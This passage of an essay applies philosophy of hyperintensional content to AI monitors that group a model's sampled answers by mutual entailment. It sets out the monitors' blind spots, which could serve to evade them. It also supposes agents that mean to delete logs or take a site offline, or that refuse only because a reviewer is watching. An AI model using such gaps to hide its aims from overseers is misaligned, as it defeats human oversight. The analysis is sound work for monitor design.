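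Williamson then offers a parallel with "furze" and "gorse", two words for the same prickly shrub. "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is gorse" sounds like a good explanation, while "Furze is as prickly as gorse because furze is furze" sounds useless. Williamson argues that because the sentences differ only in a synonym, they must mean the same and can't differ in truth, so at least one of our judgements about them is wrong.

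Williamson attributes the error to a heuristic, a quick mental rule that is usually reliable but sometimes fails. To decide whether "A because B" is true, people ask whether B would be a good answer to "Why A?" A good answer must be informative and clear, which depends on its wording as well as its content. "Furze is furze" is a bad answer to any question, so people reject the "because" sentence that contains it. The same heuristic would explain why people accept the statement about grass in one direction and reject it in the other. If so, neither pair gives us a reason to draw finer distinctions between contents.

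Fine argued that being Socrates is part of Socrates's essence but belonging to the set whose only member is Socrates is not, although neither could hold without the other. In *Essences, Heuristics, and Metaphysical Illusions*, Williamson argues that similar arguments about numbers are provably unsound, so an argument of this form can be persuasive and still fail.

Williamson thinks theories built on such judgements overfit. A scientist who adds enough adjustable parameters can make a curve pass through every data point, including the mistaken ones, but the curve will predict new data badly. He thinks philosophers do the same when they add truthmakers or topics to fit each awkward example. A simpler theory that leaves a few judgements unexplained may be closer to the truth.

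Williamson also denies that subject matter is part of content. "Mary is either guilty or not guilty" is about Mary, and replacing "Mary" with "John" makes it about John. He accepts that people using the two sentences are discussing different things, but thinks it is a mistake to project that difference onto the propositions the sentences express. Both sentences are true in all possible worlds, so by his standards they express the same proposition.

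### Replies to Williamson

Fine replies that setting aside the wording removes the apparent explanation in the furze example but not in the truth example. If we consider the shrub itself, however we name it, its being identical to itself no longer seems to explain why it is as prickly as itself, which suggests that the apparent explanation depended on the words. But if we consider the proposition that it is raining, however we name it, it still seems right that this proposition is true because it is raining. Fine adds that the difference between p and "p, or p and q" concerns which facts could make each true, not how they are phrased.

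Berto replies to the charge of overfitting by accusing the critics of underfitting, which means keeping a model so simple that it ignores good data. "2 + 2 = 4" and "3 + 3 = 6" are equally short and familiar, and neither contains "because", so a rule for judging explanations can't be why people think they say different things. Berto also observes that people usually give up an ordinary cognitive illusion once they understand it. Nobody has found an explanation that convinces competent speakers that stating both sums is saying the same thing twice.

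Williamson can reply that the difference lies in how people represent a content rather than in the content itself. Berto expects that a full theory of these representations would turn into a theory of meaning under another name. Williamson denies that his account just shifts the complexity elsewhere, because people need such heuristics anyway to work out what others believe. The encyclopedia entry lists further criticisms, including several claims that Williamson has the psychology wrong. It is fair to challenge him on this, since he agrees that his proposed heuristics must be judged by psychological evidence.

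Williamson's objection seems strongest for sentences containing "because" and weakest for plain differences of subject matter. He denies that the two sentences about guilt express different propositions, but not that they differ in whom they are about. An overseer therefore doesn't have to wait for the dispute to end, because a monitor reads sentences and can check which subjects a model mentioned.

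The warning about overfitting still applies to software. An overseer who adds a new distinction whenever two answers look wrongly merged may end up with a test that fits old examples and fails on new ones. In the second part of the debate, Fine suggests that the best evidence for a finer-grained theory would be its usefulness in applications, and Williamson agrees. A monitor's designer can apply the same standard by checking whether a proposed distinction still helps on outputs that weren't used in the design.

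### The Boolean objection

Another objection concerns negation and doesn't depend on psychology. It starts from the natural idea that "not A" is the proposition that is true exactly when A is false, which logicians call Boolean. Suppose C and D are different propositions that are true in the same worlds.

1. C and D are false in the same worlds, so "not C" and "not D" are the same proposition.
2. Negating that one proposition can give only one result, so "not not C" and "not not D" are the same proposition.
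3. "Not not C" is just C, and "not not D" is just D.
4. So C and D are the same proposition after all.

Cresswell gave a version of this argument in 2002, against accounts that give propositions an internal structure. Anyone who believes in hyperintensional differences must reject one of its steps, and both of the finer accounts reject the first. If a negation keeps the topic of the original, "2 + 2 is not 4" and "Equilateral triangles are not equiangular" are both false in every possible world but are about different things. Truthmaker semantics can distinguish the negations of C and D because "not" swaps a statement's truthmakers and falsemakers, and these can differ between C and D.

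The drawback of truthmaker semantics is its more complicated view of negation. Williamson objects that it treats what makes a sentence true and what makes it false as largely independent. He argues that if a language teacher explained exactly what would make a sentence true, it would be unreasonable to complain that the teacher had explained only half of its meaning.

Fine (2026), in *Comments on Timothy Williamson's 'Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy'*, accepts that this is a real problem and offers a solution based on a relation of exact exclusion. A patch's being red exactly excludes its being green, but its being red and round does not exactly exclude its being green, because the roundness is irrelevant. Given this relation, the truthmakers of a simple sentence determine its falsemakers, and the usual rules handle complex sentences. Fine adds that possible-worlds theorists also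 have to specify which worlds are possible. Williamson replies that exclusion is one more component and so still carries some risk of overfitting.

It is harder still to say what makes a general negative statement true, such as "there are no dragons." One answer is a huge state in which each existing thing isn't a dragon and there are no other things, but "there are no other things" is another general negative statement. Fine is willing to let the choice of truthmakers depend partly on context. This is reasonable in a theory of language, but an engineer would have to make that choice before software could apply the theory.

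### How fine should the distinctions be?

A useful account has to let "It's windy and rainy" match "It's rainy and windy". If every difference in wording made a difference in content, no two differently worded sentences would say the same thing, and each wording of an answer would need its own group.

Accounts that give propositions the structure of sentences come close to this extreme, and Williamson argues that their strictest form is inconsistent. Suppose a proposition can be built in only one way. "Impossibly p" is the same as "necessarily, not p", but the first applies "impossibly" to p and the second applies "necessarily" to "not p". If they are the same proposition, then "impossibly" must be "necessarily" and p must be "not p", which is absurd. Fine replies that only basic operations count as ways of building a proposition, but Williamson considers the line between basic and non-basic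 operations arbitrary.

Between the extremes, the right choice depends on what the comparison is for. *Logics of Synonymy* (Hornischer, 2020) gives arguments for several levels of fineness. One is based on what sentences communicate. "John is American or Californian" sounds odd, and a natural explanation is that it communicates no more than "John is American", so the speaker should have used the shorter sentence. By the same reasoning, "p" and "p, or p and q" communicate the same thing, so they count as the same. Another argument is that sentences say the same thing if an explanation of one easily converts into an explanation of the other. This can favour treating "p" and "p, or p and q" as different.

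Could we at least arrange all these tests on a single scale from coarse to fine, and choose a point on it? The encyclopedia's authors give an example, inspired by Hornischer's *Hyperintensionality and Synonymy* (2017), which shows that we can't. Lois Lane doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. Consider four statements:

- A: Clark loves the Guggenheim.
- B: The sentence "Clark loves the Guggenheim" is true.
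- C: Clark is in New York.
- D: Superman is in New York.

Lois understands how truth works, so she knows A if and only if she knows B. But she doesn't know that Superman is Clark, so she can know C without knowing D.

Adding "because Clark loves the Guggenheim" makes one statement false and the other true. It is false that Clark loves the Guggenheim because Clark loves the Guggenheim, since a fact doesn't explain itself. But the sentence "Clark loves the Guggenheim" is true because Clark loves the Guggenheim. Using a different name for Clark doesn't make this kind of difference. If Clark is in New York because he loves the museum, then so is Superman, because they are the same man.

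| Pair | "Lois Lane knows that …" | "… because Clark loves the Guggenheim" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | same | different |
| C and D | different | same |

Neither test is finer than the other. A monitor that groups statements by what someone knows will merge some that differ in their explanations and split others whose explanations are the same. Splitting statements whenever either test separates them would catch every difference that either test detects, but it would produce false splits for anyone who cares about only one of the tests. Each further test would make the groups smaller and closer to the original wording.

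### What subject matter costs

Hornischer also proves that preserving subject matter requires giving something up in logic. The proof starts from the principle that two sentences with the same meaning must be about the same thing. Hornischer makes this precise by assuming that distinct basic sentences such as p and q are about different things, so a sentence that contains q can't have the same subject matter as one that doesn't.

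A first attempt to satisfy the principle replaces possible worlds with looser scenarios, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. This separates "p and not p" from "q and not q", because p can be both true and false in a scenario where q is not. But under the standard rules for these four values, "p" and "p or (p and q)" still have the same value in every scenario.

The general result covers any theory that gives each sentence a value in each situation and counts sentences as synonymous when their values always match. It makes two assumptions:

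- The values have an order. "A and B" never has a higher value than A, and A never has a higher value than "A or B".
- "A and (A or B)" always has the same value as "A or (A and B)".

By the first assumption, "p and (p or q)" has a value no higher than p, and p has a value no higher than "p or (p and q)". By the second, the two compound statements have equal values, so p, which lies between them, has the same value as both. So p is synonymous with "p and (p or q)", which contains q. Synonymy therefore can't preserve subject matter if both assumptions hold.

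Probabilities satisfy both assumptions. "A and B" is never more probable than A, A is never more probable than "A or B", and the two sentences in the second assumption always have the same probability. A judge that compares answers only by their probabilities therefore can't distinguish p from "p, or p and q", even if every probability is exactly right. Lowering the threshold for a match would only make the judge treat more answers as the same.

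An account that preserves subject matter has to give up at least one assumption. Truthmaker semantics gives up the first. The state of Johnny's having ice cream and chocolate is an exact truthmaker for "p and q" but not for p or for q. Combining truth with topic gives it up too. Suppose we add the value "off topic" to "true" and "false", and one off-topic part makes the whole sentence off topic. If p is true and q is off topic, both "p and q" and "p or q" are off topic. The first assumption would then require "off topic" to rank no higher than "true" and no lower, which is impossible for two different values.

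Giving up the second assumption is less common. Hornischer offers some evidence for doing so, based on a well-known experiment about a woman called Linda. Someone wondering which possibility is likelier might sensibly say "Linda is a bank teller, or she is a bank teller and an activist." It is hard to imagine anyone saying "Linda is a bank teller, and she is a bank teller or an activist", because the second half only makes a weaker claim than the first. But, as Hornischer partly acknowledges, this may show only that the second sentence is odd to say, not that its meaning is different.

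Hornischer concludes that there are probably several equally good notions of synonymy. Hornischer also proves that four notions that preserve subject matter each combine a standard of logical equivalence with a standard of sameness of subject matter. An overseer who wants to preserve subject matter can therefore choose the two standards separately. For example, someone tracking which topics a model discusses can count "The door is locked" and "The door is not locked" as having the same subject matter, but still treat them as different statements because they differ in truth value.

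### Trained judges and a single test

A trained NLI model, however, predicts the label that an annotator would probably choose, without examining possible worlds. Annotators rarely treat an arithmetical truth as following from a caption about dogs, so the model may well label "2 + 2 = 4" and the statement about triangles as neutral and keep them apart. An overseer would want this result, but it would come from patterns in the training data and not from a rule about subject matter.

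But the same kind of model may also separate logically equivalent statements by accident and group together statements that aren't equivalent, as with "kiwano" and "kiwi" in Chejarla's audit. Its groups can therefore be finer than a possible-worlds account would make them in some places and coarser in others.

Improving the judge won't necessarily help. A general-purpose language model that is given a strict definition of entailment in its prompt and applies it correctly should accept that any two theorems entail each other. The better it reasons, the more theorems it will merge. A weaker judge might have kept them apart only because it missed the equivalence.

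We therefore can't expect better engineering to produce a single test that serves every purpose. Mutual entailment tests whether two statements are true in the same situations, which is what matters for many factual answers. An overseer who also needs to know what the model was talking about, or what would explain why its answer is true, has to ask that separately and check that the judge's groups keep apart answers that differ in these ways.

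## Which value-relevant distinctions can be lost when answers are merged?

A monitor can lose a value-relevant distinction because strict mutual entailment itself counts two outputs as the same, in which case a better judge will only merge them more reliably. It can also lose a distinction that the strict test would keep, because the judge applies the test loosely or is prompted to ignore something. Improving the judge or the prompt can fix only the second kind of loss, so it helps to know the source of the loss for each distinction.

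### Permission

In the Oxford debate with Williamson, Fine imagines telling Johnny, "You may have ice cream." Johnny would like chocolate too, and argues as follows:

1. I may have ice cream.
2. Having ice cream is equivalent to having ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate.
3. So I may have ice cream, or ice cream and chocolate.
4. Anyone who may do X or Y may do either one.
5. So I may have ice cream and chocolate.

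Anything could take the place of the chocolate, so if the argument worked, permission to do one thing would be permission to do it along with anything else. Fine rejects step 3. The two descriptions have different truthmakers, so one can't always replace the other after "may". He grants that the other side has a case. Someone who prefers possible worlds can accept step 3 and reject step 4, treating the free choice as something that "or" merely suggests, much as "some" suggests "not all".

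Suppose an agent summarizes its instructions. In some samples it writes "I may read the logs", and in others "I may read the logs, or read the logs and delete them." On the usual possible-worlds account, "I may do A" is true if A happens in at least one acceptable world. Any world where the agent reads and deletes the logs is also a world where it reads them, so the two sentences entail each other. A judge that applies this account correctly will merge them, although most readers would think only the second lets the agent delete anything.

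The entailment standard causes this loss, at least when the judge combines it with the usual account of "may". On Fine's account, the two sentences aren't equivalent, so a strict judge wouldn't merge them. A prompt that asks only whether one sentence entails the other doesn't specify which account to use.

### Obligation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example for "ought". Perhaps you ought to call your sister, but it seems wrong to say that you ought to call your sister and be identical to yourself. Everyone is self-identical in every possible world, so calling your sister is equivalent to calling her and being identical to yourself. If "you ought to do A" means that A happens in all the best worlds, the two obligations also entail each other.

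An agent is unlikely to write that it ought to be identical to itself, but it might write "I ought to warn the user, and either keep the logs or delete them." The part about the logs is true whatever the agent does, so on the same account of "ought" the strict test merges this sentence with "I ought to warn the user." But the longer sentence shows that the agent has deletion in mind and suggests that it thinks the choice is its own.

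Additions like this are probably rare, but models often choose between "may" and "should". Strict mutual entailment keeps those two apart, but looser checks that accept one-way entailment can merge them. For obligations, a loose judge is therefore likely to do more harm in practice than strict mutual entailment.

### Aims and side effects

Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling may know that it will hurt without intending to be in pain. People don't intend everything that follows from what they intend. Khaitovich and Özgün (2025), in *Hyperintensional Intention*, defend a stronger claim, that a person can intend one thing without intending another even when the person knows that the two are equivalent. They give three examples:

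- A patient will certainly lose his teeth without treatment, and treatment lowers the chance to 50%. By agreeing to it, he intends to have a 50% chance of saving his teeth. He doesn't intend to have a 50% chance of losing them.
- A citizen pays her taxes to avoid legal trouble. She knows that the monarch always spends tax money on official ceremonies, but she doesn't intend her money to go on ceremonies.
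- A customer asks a railway clerk for a ticket for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this is the train that leaves platform 2 at 13:00. The clerk intends to sell a ticket for train (2;13), but the platform and the time play no part in the intention.

Everyone in these cases knows about the equivalence, so ignorance can't explain them. Khaitovich and Özgün explain the patient's and the citizen's cases with a control constraint, under which people intend only what they believe they control. The patient can reduce the risk to his teeth but can't change the risk that remains. The clerk's case depends on relevance, since the platform and the time don't matter to the problem the clerk is solving.

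The patient's two descriptions are strictly equivalent, but the citizen's are equivalent only given the monarch's customs, and the clerk's only given the timetable. A judge that doesn't know the customs would find that "her taxes go on ceremonies" entails "she pays her taxes" but not the reverse, and would keep the two descriptions separate. If an overseer tells the judge about the customs, it merges them. Background knowledge that prevents false splits elsewhere can therefore erase the difference between an aim and its known consequences.

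The simplest logic of intention counts a person as intending A if A is true in every world where the person's intentions are fulfilled. It therefore counts them as intending every consequence of what they intend, including the pain at the dentist. In 2023, Bob Beddor and Simon Goldstein added that A must bear on the person's decision problem, which they represented as a division of the possible worlds into rival options. This requirement rules out many side effects. But two basic statements that are true in the same worlds divide the worlds in the same way, so the logic still counts a person who intends one as intending the other.

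Khaitovich and Özgün instead treat decision problems as basic objects that can combine into larger problems. Each basic statement comes with a set of problems that making it true would help to solve. A person then intends A if two conditions hold:

- A is true in every world where the person's intentions are fulfilled.
- Making A true would at least partly solve the problem the person is facing.

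The proof that someone can intend one of two equivalent statements without intending the other uses only one possible world and three problems. We can read it as the tax case. Problem a is how to avoid legal trouble, b is how to fund the ceremonies, and c combines the two. Paying the tax helps with a and c, while having it spent on ceremonies helps with b and c. Both things happen in the only possible world, so the statements describing them are equivalent. The citizen faces problem a, so she intends to pay the tax but does not intend it to be spent on ceremonies. If she faced c, she would intend both.

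The logic keeps several principles that make intentions useful for planning. Nobody intends both A and its opposite. A person intends "A and B" exactly when they intend each of them, though some philosophers dispute this. If B has to be true whenever A is, a person who intends A also intends B, provided B bears on their problem.

That last principle has an awkward result when a general weighs civilian deaths while choosing a target and accepts them as a cost. If the deaths are part of the general's decision problem, the logic seems to count them as intended, although many people would call them a foreseen side effect. A defender can reply that the problem was only how to destroy the target. But the logic takes the decision problem as given, so someone has to work out what it was by other means.

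An overseer would have to do this for pairs of plans such as these:

- "I'll migrate the database, which will take the site offline for an hour."
- "I'll take the site offline for an hour by migrating the database."

Both plans are true if the agent migrates the database and this takes the site offline for an hour, and neither is true otherwise. Strict mutual entailment therefore holds, so the standard itself causes the loss. The downtime looks like a side effect in the first plan and the aim in the second. If an engineer then finds a way to migrate without downtime, an agent with the first plan has good reason to use it, while an agent that wants the site offline has none.

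The strict test does better if the agent states its aim outright. "My aim is to migrate the database" can be true while "My aim is to take the site offline" is false, and vice versa, because an agent could have either aim without the other. A strict judge therefore treats the two sentences as different in meaning, even if the two events always occur together. The same holds for anything else the agent states about its attitude instead of leaving the reader to infer it.

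### Reasons for an action

Two outputs can report the same action but give different reasons for it. "I refused because the request was illegal" and "I refused because a reviewer would see my answer" both report a refusal, but only the first suggests that the model would refuse if nobody were reviewing its answers. Neither sentence entails the other, so the strict test separates them.

Monitors that compare only actions or final answers can't distinguish between different reasons for the same action or answer. Methods that merge multiple-choice answers whenever they select the same option ignore those reasons by design. The grading prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* likewise instructs the judge to ignore any explanation, which makes sense for checking whether an answer is correct. But a monitor that used the same instruction would treat a model that refuses on principle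 like one that refuses because it might get caught.

Answers are harder to compare when the grounds they give are equivalent. "I recommended the operation because it has a 40% chance of success" sounds like a reason, while "I recommended the operation because it has a 60% chance of failure" sounds perverse. If "because" can distinguish equivalent grounds, the first sentence may be true and the second false, and a strict judge should treat them as different answers. Williamson would say that they express the same content and that we reject the second only because it would be an unhelpful answer to "Why?"

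The question also affects what an agent counts as intending. Khaitovich and Özgün mention recent accounts on which an agent controls an outcome only if its actions are central to explaining why the outcome happened. Two equivalent outcomes can have different explanations, so on these accounts an agent may control one but not the other.

### Gains and losses

The encyclopedia's first example of a hyperintensional difference is about a job application. If every application either succeeds or fails, "You have a 40% chance of succeeding" and "You have a 60% chance of failing" entail each other, yet people are more likely to expect a good outcome after hearing the first. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

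The best-known demonstration is in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Students chose between two programmes for responding to a disease outbreak expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a 1/3 chance of saving all 600 and a 2/3 chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a 1/3 chance that nobody would die and a 2/3 chance that all 600 would. In that group, only 22% chose the first programme.

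Mandel (2015) argues in *Communicating numeric quantities in context* that the two groups faced the same choice only if people read "200 of the 600 live" as "exactly 200 live", which means that 400 die. In a similar experiment about 600 people in a war-torn region, Mandel asked participants what they took the number to mean. Of these, 64% said "at least" and only 30% said "exactly". The framing effect appeared only among those who read the number as a minimum.

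On that reading, the participants had good reason to choose differently. "At least 200 people will be saved" allows for everyone to live, and "at least 400 people will die" allows for everyone to die. Neither statement entails the other, and both are true only if exactly 200 people live. A judge that interprets the numbers as most of Mandel's participants did should keep the two descriptions separate, but one that treats the numbers as exact will merge them.

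Mandel also spelled out both halves of the outcome, so the first option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved". The share who answered "at least" fell to 24%, 59% said "exactly", and the framing effect disappeared. This suggests that the effect comes from incomplete descriptions rather than from the choice between positive and negative words.

A larger experiment points to a mixture of the two. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, gave 1,697 American adults four such choices each. With the usual incomplete descriptions, participants chose the risky option 23.8% of the time when outcomes were worded as gains and 47.5% when they were worded as losses. When both options were fully described, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, so about 40% of the effect remained. DeKay notes that earlier studies mostly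 found no effect with complete descriptions, but typically had fewer than 100 people read them.

DeKay's best explanation is that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", so the wording still makes the safe option look better in one version than in the other. Another explanation is possible, because a quarter of Mandel's participants still read the number as a minimum after seeing the full description. Under either explanation, completing the description removes much of the difference, but perhaps not all.

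### Framing effects in language models

Researchers have recently tested whether the wording of a choice also affects language models. These experiments vary the wording of prompts, while a monitor groups a model's answers. The experiments still matter to an overseer because a model's answer is often used to prompt another model.

Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used four scenarios, in which 600 people, $600,000, 600 machines or 600 hectares were at risk. Each model chose between a safe option that kept a third of what was at risk and a gamble that kept all or none of it. Before choosing, the model could sometimes read a few cards with information such as the cost or the worst case. The table gives the percentage of safe choices with no cards, and the gap between the gain and loss wordings in percentage points.

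| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, up to 2 cards | Gap, up to 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 79 | 44 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 69 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 62 | 11 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 60 | 36 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 41 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 27 | 17 | 7 |

Without cards, every model chose the safe option much less often when the wording was about losses. The cards usually narrowed this gap (which Chandramouli and Gernand computed before rounding), but that isn't clear evidence that information removes framing effects. Most of the cards counted against the gamble, which gave the models a separate reason to choose the safe option, and the prompt format also changed when cards were available.

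All six models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and in the experiment they answered without first reasoning at length, which may matter a great deal. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, tested 20 models on risky choices and found two clusters, conversational models that were sensitive to gain and loss wording and reasoning models that were not. Comparisons between pairs of open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor in the difference.

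But reasoning doesn't seem to remove the effect from advice. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, careers and legal rights, and asked seven models whether the person should go ahead. One version of each scenario gave the chance of a good outcome, such as "80% chance of success", and another gave the equivalent chance of not getting it, "20% chance of not succeeding". The models could answer yes, no or uncertain.

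The answer changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, but it flipped between yes and no in only 0.6%. The most common change was from uncertain on the gain version to no on the loss version, followed by a change from yes to uncertain. GPT-4o-mini changed its answer 63% of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which both reason before answering, changed theirs in about a third of cases.

The two findings may be compatible. A reasoning model can calculate that a guaranteed 200 and a 1/3 chance of 600 have the same expected value, but no calculation can determine how good the odds must be before someone should change careers. The line between "uncertain" and "no" is vague, so even a small effect of wording could change an answer from one to the other. Zhang and colleagues also found that wording mattered more than ordinary variation between repeated answers. In a follow-up test on three models,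 putting the probabilities into a standard form reduced the changes from 34% to 7%.

Suppose one model writes risk summaries and another decides how to act on them. The first writes "80% chance of success" in some samples and "20% chance of not succeeding" in others. These statements entail each other, so merging them is correct by the standard of strict mutual entailment, and a monitor using that standard reports that the first model is consistent. However, the second model may act differently depending on which summary it receives.

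### Confidence and endorsement

"I guess Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of France" differ in how confident the speaker sounds. They don't strictly entail each other, since a speaker can guess wrongly and Paris could be the capital without anyone guessing that it is. The grouping prompt in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* still merges them because it includes an instruction to ignore hedging. The prompt also defines sameness as mutual entailment, so the judge has to apply that definition to the answers without their hedges.

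This suits the method's purpose of making a model sound as confident as it should. The method uses the groups to count how many samples support an answer, and a hedged "Paris" supports Paris as much as a blunt one. It can measure how confident an answer sounds in a separate step, using several language models whose ratings correlate with human ratings at about 0.85.

A monitor that reused the grouping prompt without the separate step would miss overconfidence. If version one of a model answered a difficult medical question with "my best guess is drug A" and version two answered "it is certainly drug A", the monitor would put all the answers from both versions in one group. But if drug A is the wrong choice, a patient is more likely to question the first version than the second. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* proposes a measure of surprise that reflects this difference. Wrong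 answers that readers consistently found confident scored 2.93, over five times as much as any of the other three categories it compares.

Telling a judge to look past the speaker's attitude to the "core meaning" could also hide whether a model endorses a claim. "Some people say the vaccine is dangerous" reports an opinion, while "The vaccine is dangerous" asserts it. The strict test counts these as different, since people can say things that aren't true. But a judge following that instruction might well treat "some people say" as another hedge and merge the two answers.

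Even without such an instruction, a judge may merge claims that differ in confidence or risk if its prompt asks loosely whether two texts "say the same thing". People also merge such claims. In *Paraphrasing, textual entailment, and semantic similarity above word level*, annotators found mutual entailment in only 64% of the sentence pairs they had judged to be paraphrases, one-way entailment in 28%, and no entailment in 8%. One pair in the last group equated having a higher chance of getting something with getting it. An overseer who asks for paraphrases will therefore get looser groups than one who asks for entailment in both directions, and may find "this raises the chance of a cure" grouped with "this cures".

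### Loaded and neutral words

If "The company let 200 people go" is just a gentler way to report "The company fired 200 people", the two sentences entail each other and the strict test merges them. Other loaded words add to what a sentence claims. "The guard murdered the prisoner" entails "The guard killed the prisoner", but not the reverse, because a killing in self-defence isn't a murder. Similarly, saying that an agent "destroyed evidence" rather than "cleaned up old logs" adds the claim that the logs were evidence. The strict test separates these pairs, but a check that accepts one-way entailment can merge them.

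Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether NLI models or language-model judges group loaded and neutral words for the same act together. Research on euphemism comes closest. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) gave GPT-4o sentences in English and Turkish and asked whether a particular term in each was euphemistic or literal. The prompt explained that euphemisms soften harsh or taboo subjects such as death and firing.

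A judge might recognize "let go" as a euphemism every time and still merge it with "fired", since knowing that one phrase is a polite version of the other is a good reason to think they report the same event. To find out how a particular judge handles such pairs, an overseer would have to write some and test the judge on them.

### Is the difference only one of tone?

A sceptic can accept all these examples and still defend mutual entailment, arguing that the differences are in tone or suggestion and the content is the same. "Let go" is more polite than "fired", "60% chance of failure" sounds gloomier than "40% chance of success", and Johnny's extra chocolate depends on what "or" suggests. On this view, merging the outputs is correct. This is Williamson's general objection applied to monitoring.

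The sceptic's reply covers fewer cases than it first seems to. Whether a model refused on principle and whether it meant to take the site offline are both facts about the model. "I guess" also conveys something about the speaker that could be false. A judge that merges outputs differing in these ways loses content, even if a politely worded sentence expressed it. The sceptic has a stronger case with pure euphemisms, complementary probabilities and additions that make no logical difference.

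What a speaker suggests can be worth keeping even when two answers are logically equivalent. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* argues that a speaker's choice of frame implicitly communicates a reference point, so it is a mistake to judge listeners by logical equivalence alone. A doctor who says that a treatment fails 60% of the time may be signalling that this is worse than usual. This supports the sceptic's claim that the difference lies in what the speaker suggests, but a patient who hears instead that the treatment succeeds 40% of the time still misses that information.

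An overseer who cares about effects on readers has little reason to care whether philosophers classify something as content or tone. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, three people rated pairs of model replies, one to the gain version of a scenario and one to the loss version, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, they rated the replies to the loss versions as conveying more risk (3.51 against 3.24) and giving firmer direction (3.55 against 3.23). The differences are modest and the raters agreed only moderately, but even a modest shift in the advice of a widely used model could change many decisions.

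The case is weaker for an overseer who wants to predict what a model will do. The framing experiments show that the wording a model reads affects its choices, but they don't show that the wording it writes predicts those choices. Sampling also varies phrasing at random, so a single use of "fired" instead of "let go" is weak evidence of what the model will do. A consistent preference across many samples might be better evidence.

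The two are plausibly linked in agents that keep notes. An agent that writes "this will lose 400 of the 600 records" may reread that line later, when choosing between a safe option and a gamble. If it responds to wording as the models without cards did, it will be more likely to gamble than if it had written "this will keep 200 of the 600 records". An overseer could test this by rewriting the note in the other frame, restarting the agent from the same point and comparing its choices.

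## What does a monitor miss when it relies on these groups?

Suppose an overseer samples ten plans from an agent. Eight say "I'll migrate the database, which will take the site offline for an hour", and two say "I'll take the site offline for an hour by migrating the database." Both wordings are true in the same situations, so a perfect strict judge puts all ten plans in one group, even though the downtime looks like a side effect in eight of them and the aim in the other two. If the software kept them apart, the entropy in nats would be

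−(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50.

With everything in one group it is 0, exactly as if the agent had written the first plan ten times.

The overseer can't fix this by lowering the threshold for an alarm. A score computed from group labels depends only on how many answers carry each label, so swapping one member of a group for another leaves it unchanged. The mixed batch and a batch of ten harmless plans both score 0, so any threshold that flags one also flags the other. Counting the groups, measuring the largest group or training a classifier on the labels fails for the same reason. Sampling a hundred plans instead of ten doesn't help either, because all hundred join the same group. If a developer trains a model against such a monitor, the training doesn't directly push the model to remove differences that don't affect the score.

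The sampled text still contains the difference, so a person who reads enough of the text can find it. Someone who reads one of the ten plans at random has a 20% chance of seeing the unusual wording. Reading three raises the chance to 53%, and five to 78%. If the software displays only the most common plan from each group, the chance is zero.

The opposite error produces false alarms. The table shows what an overseer would see after some correct and incorrect groupings.

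| What the agent wrote | What the judge did | Group sizes | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten plans with the same aim | Grouped them correctly | 10 | 0 |
| Ten plans with the same aim | Split off two as a pair | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten plans with the same aim | Split off two separately | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| Eight plans with one aim, two with another | Separated them correctly | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| Eight plans with one aim, two with another | Merged one of the two with the eight | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
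| Eight plans with one aim, two with another | Merged both with the eight | 10 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of 0.4, the monitor flags the harmless batch after either false split and misses the mixed batch after either false merge. An overseer tired of false alarms may raise the threshold above 0.50 or 0.64. The monitor will then miss the mixed batch even when the judge separates it correctly.

### Information lost on the way to the groups

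Liang and colleagues explain this kind of loss with a general argument about where an overseer can measure a model's uncertainty. They distinguish four places, starting deep inside the network:

- Component updates. A language model passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers, and each component of a layer adds something to it. These separate additions are the most detailed thing to measure.
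- Hidden states. A hidden state is the running total of the additions at some point in the stack.
- Token probabilities. The model converts its hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
- Meaning groups. The overseer samples whole answers and uses some relation of sameness to sort them.

Each of these can be calculated from the one before it, but the calculation loses information. Different sets of additions can have the same total. The model normalizes the hidden state before converting it into probabilities, so two states that differ only in scale give the same probabilities. Grouping answers by meaning discards their wording.

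Liang and colleagues then prove that an overseer can't recover a property from one of these stages alone if two situations look identical at that stage but differ in the property. Any method that reads only that stage, or anything calculated from it, gets the same input in both situations and so has to give the same output. For example, the batch of eight and two and the batch of ten have identical group labels, but only one of them contains a plan that aims at downtime.

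The result also means that an overseer can safely ignore everything except the groups when the property depends only on them. One such property is whether a model's answers agree on the capital of France.

The model's parameters determine the first three stages. Someone outside the model has to supply only the rule for deciding which answers mean the same thing. Two overseers with the same model and the same ten answers can therefore get different groups, and each has chosen, perhaps without noticing, which differences between answers to ignore.

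An overseer could read hidden states instead. They contain more information, but it is harder to use. Extracting it usually requires access to the model's internals and a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples. To detect an agent's aims, someone would first have to collect hidden states and label them by aim. Liang and colleagues also cite evidence that probes generalize poorly to new kinds of data. For the database plans, a probe would be a laborious way to find a difference that anyone can see in the text. Hidden states would matter more if the agent was aiming for the downtime but wrote the innocent-looking plan all ten times, because comparing the plans could not reveal that.

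### A test of the order

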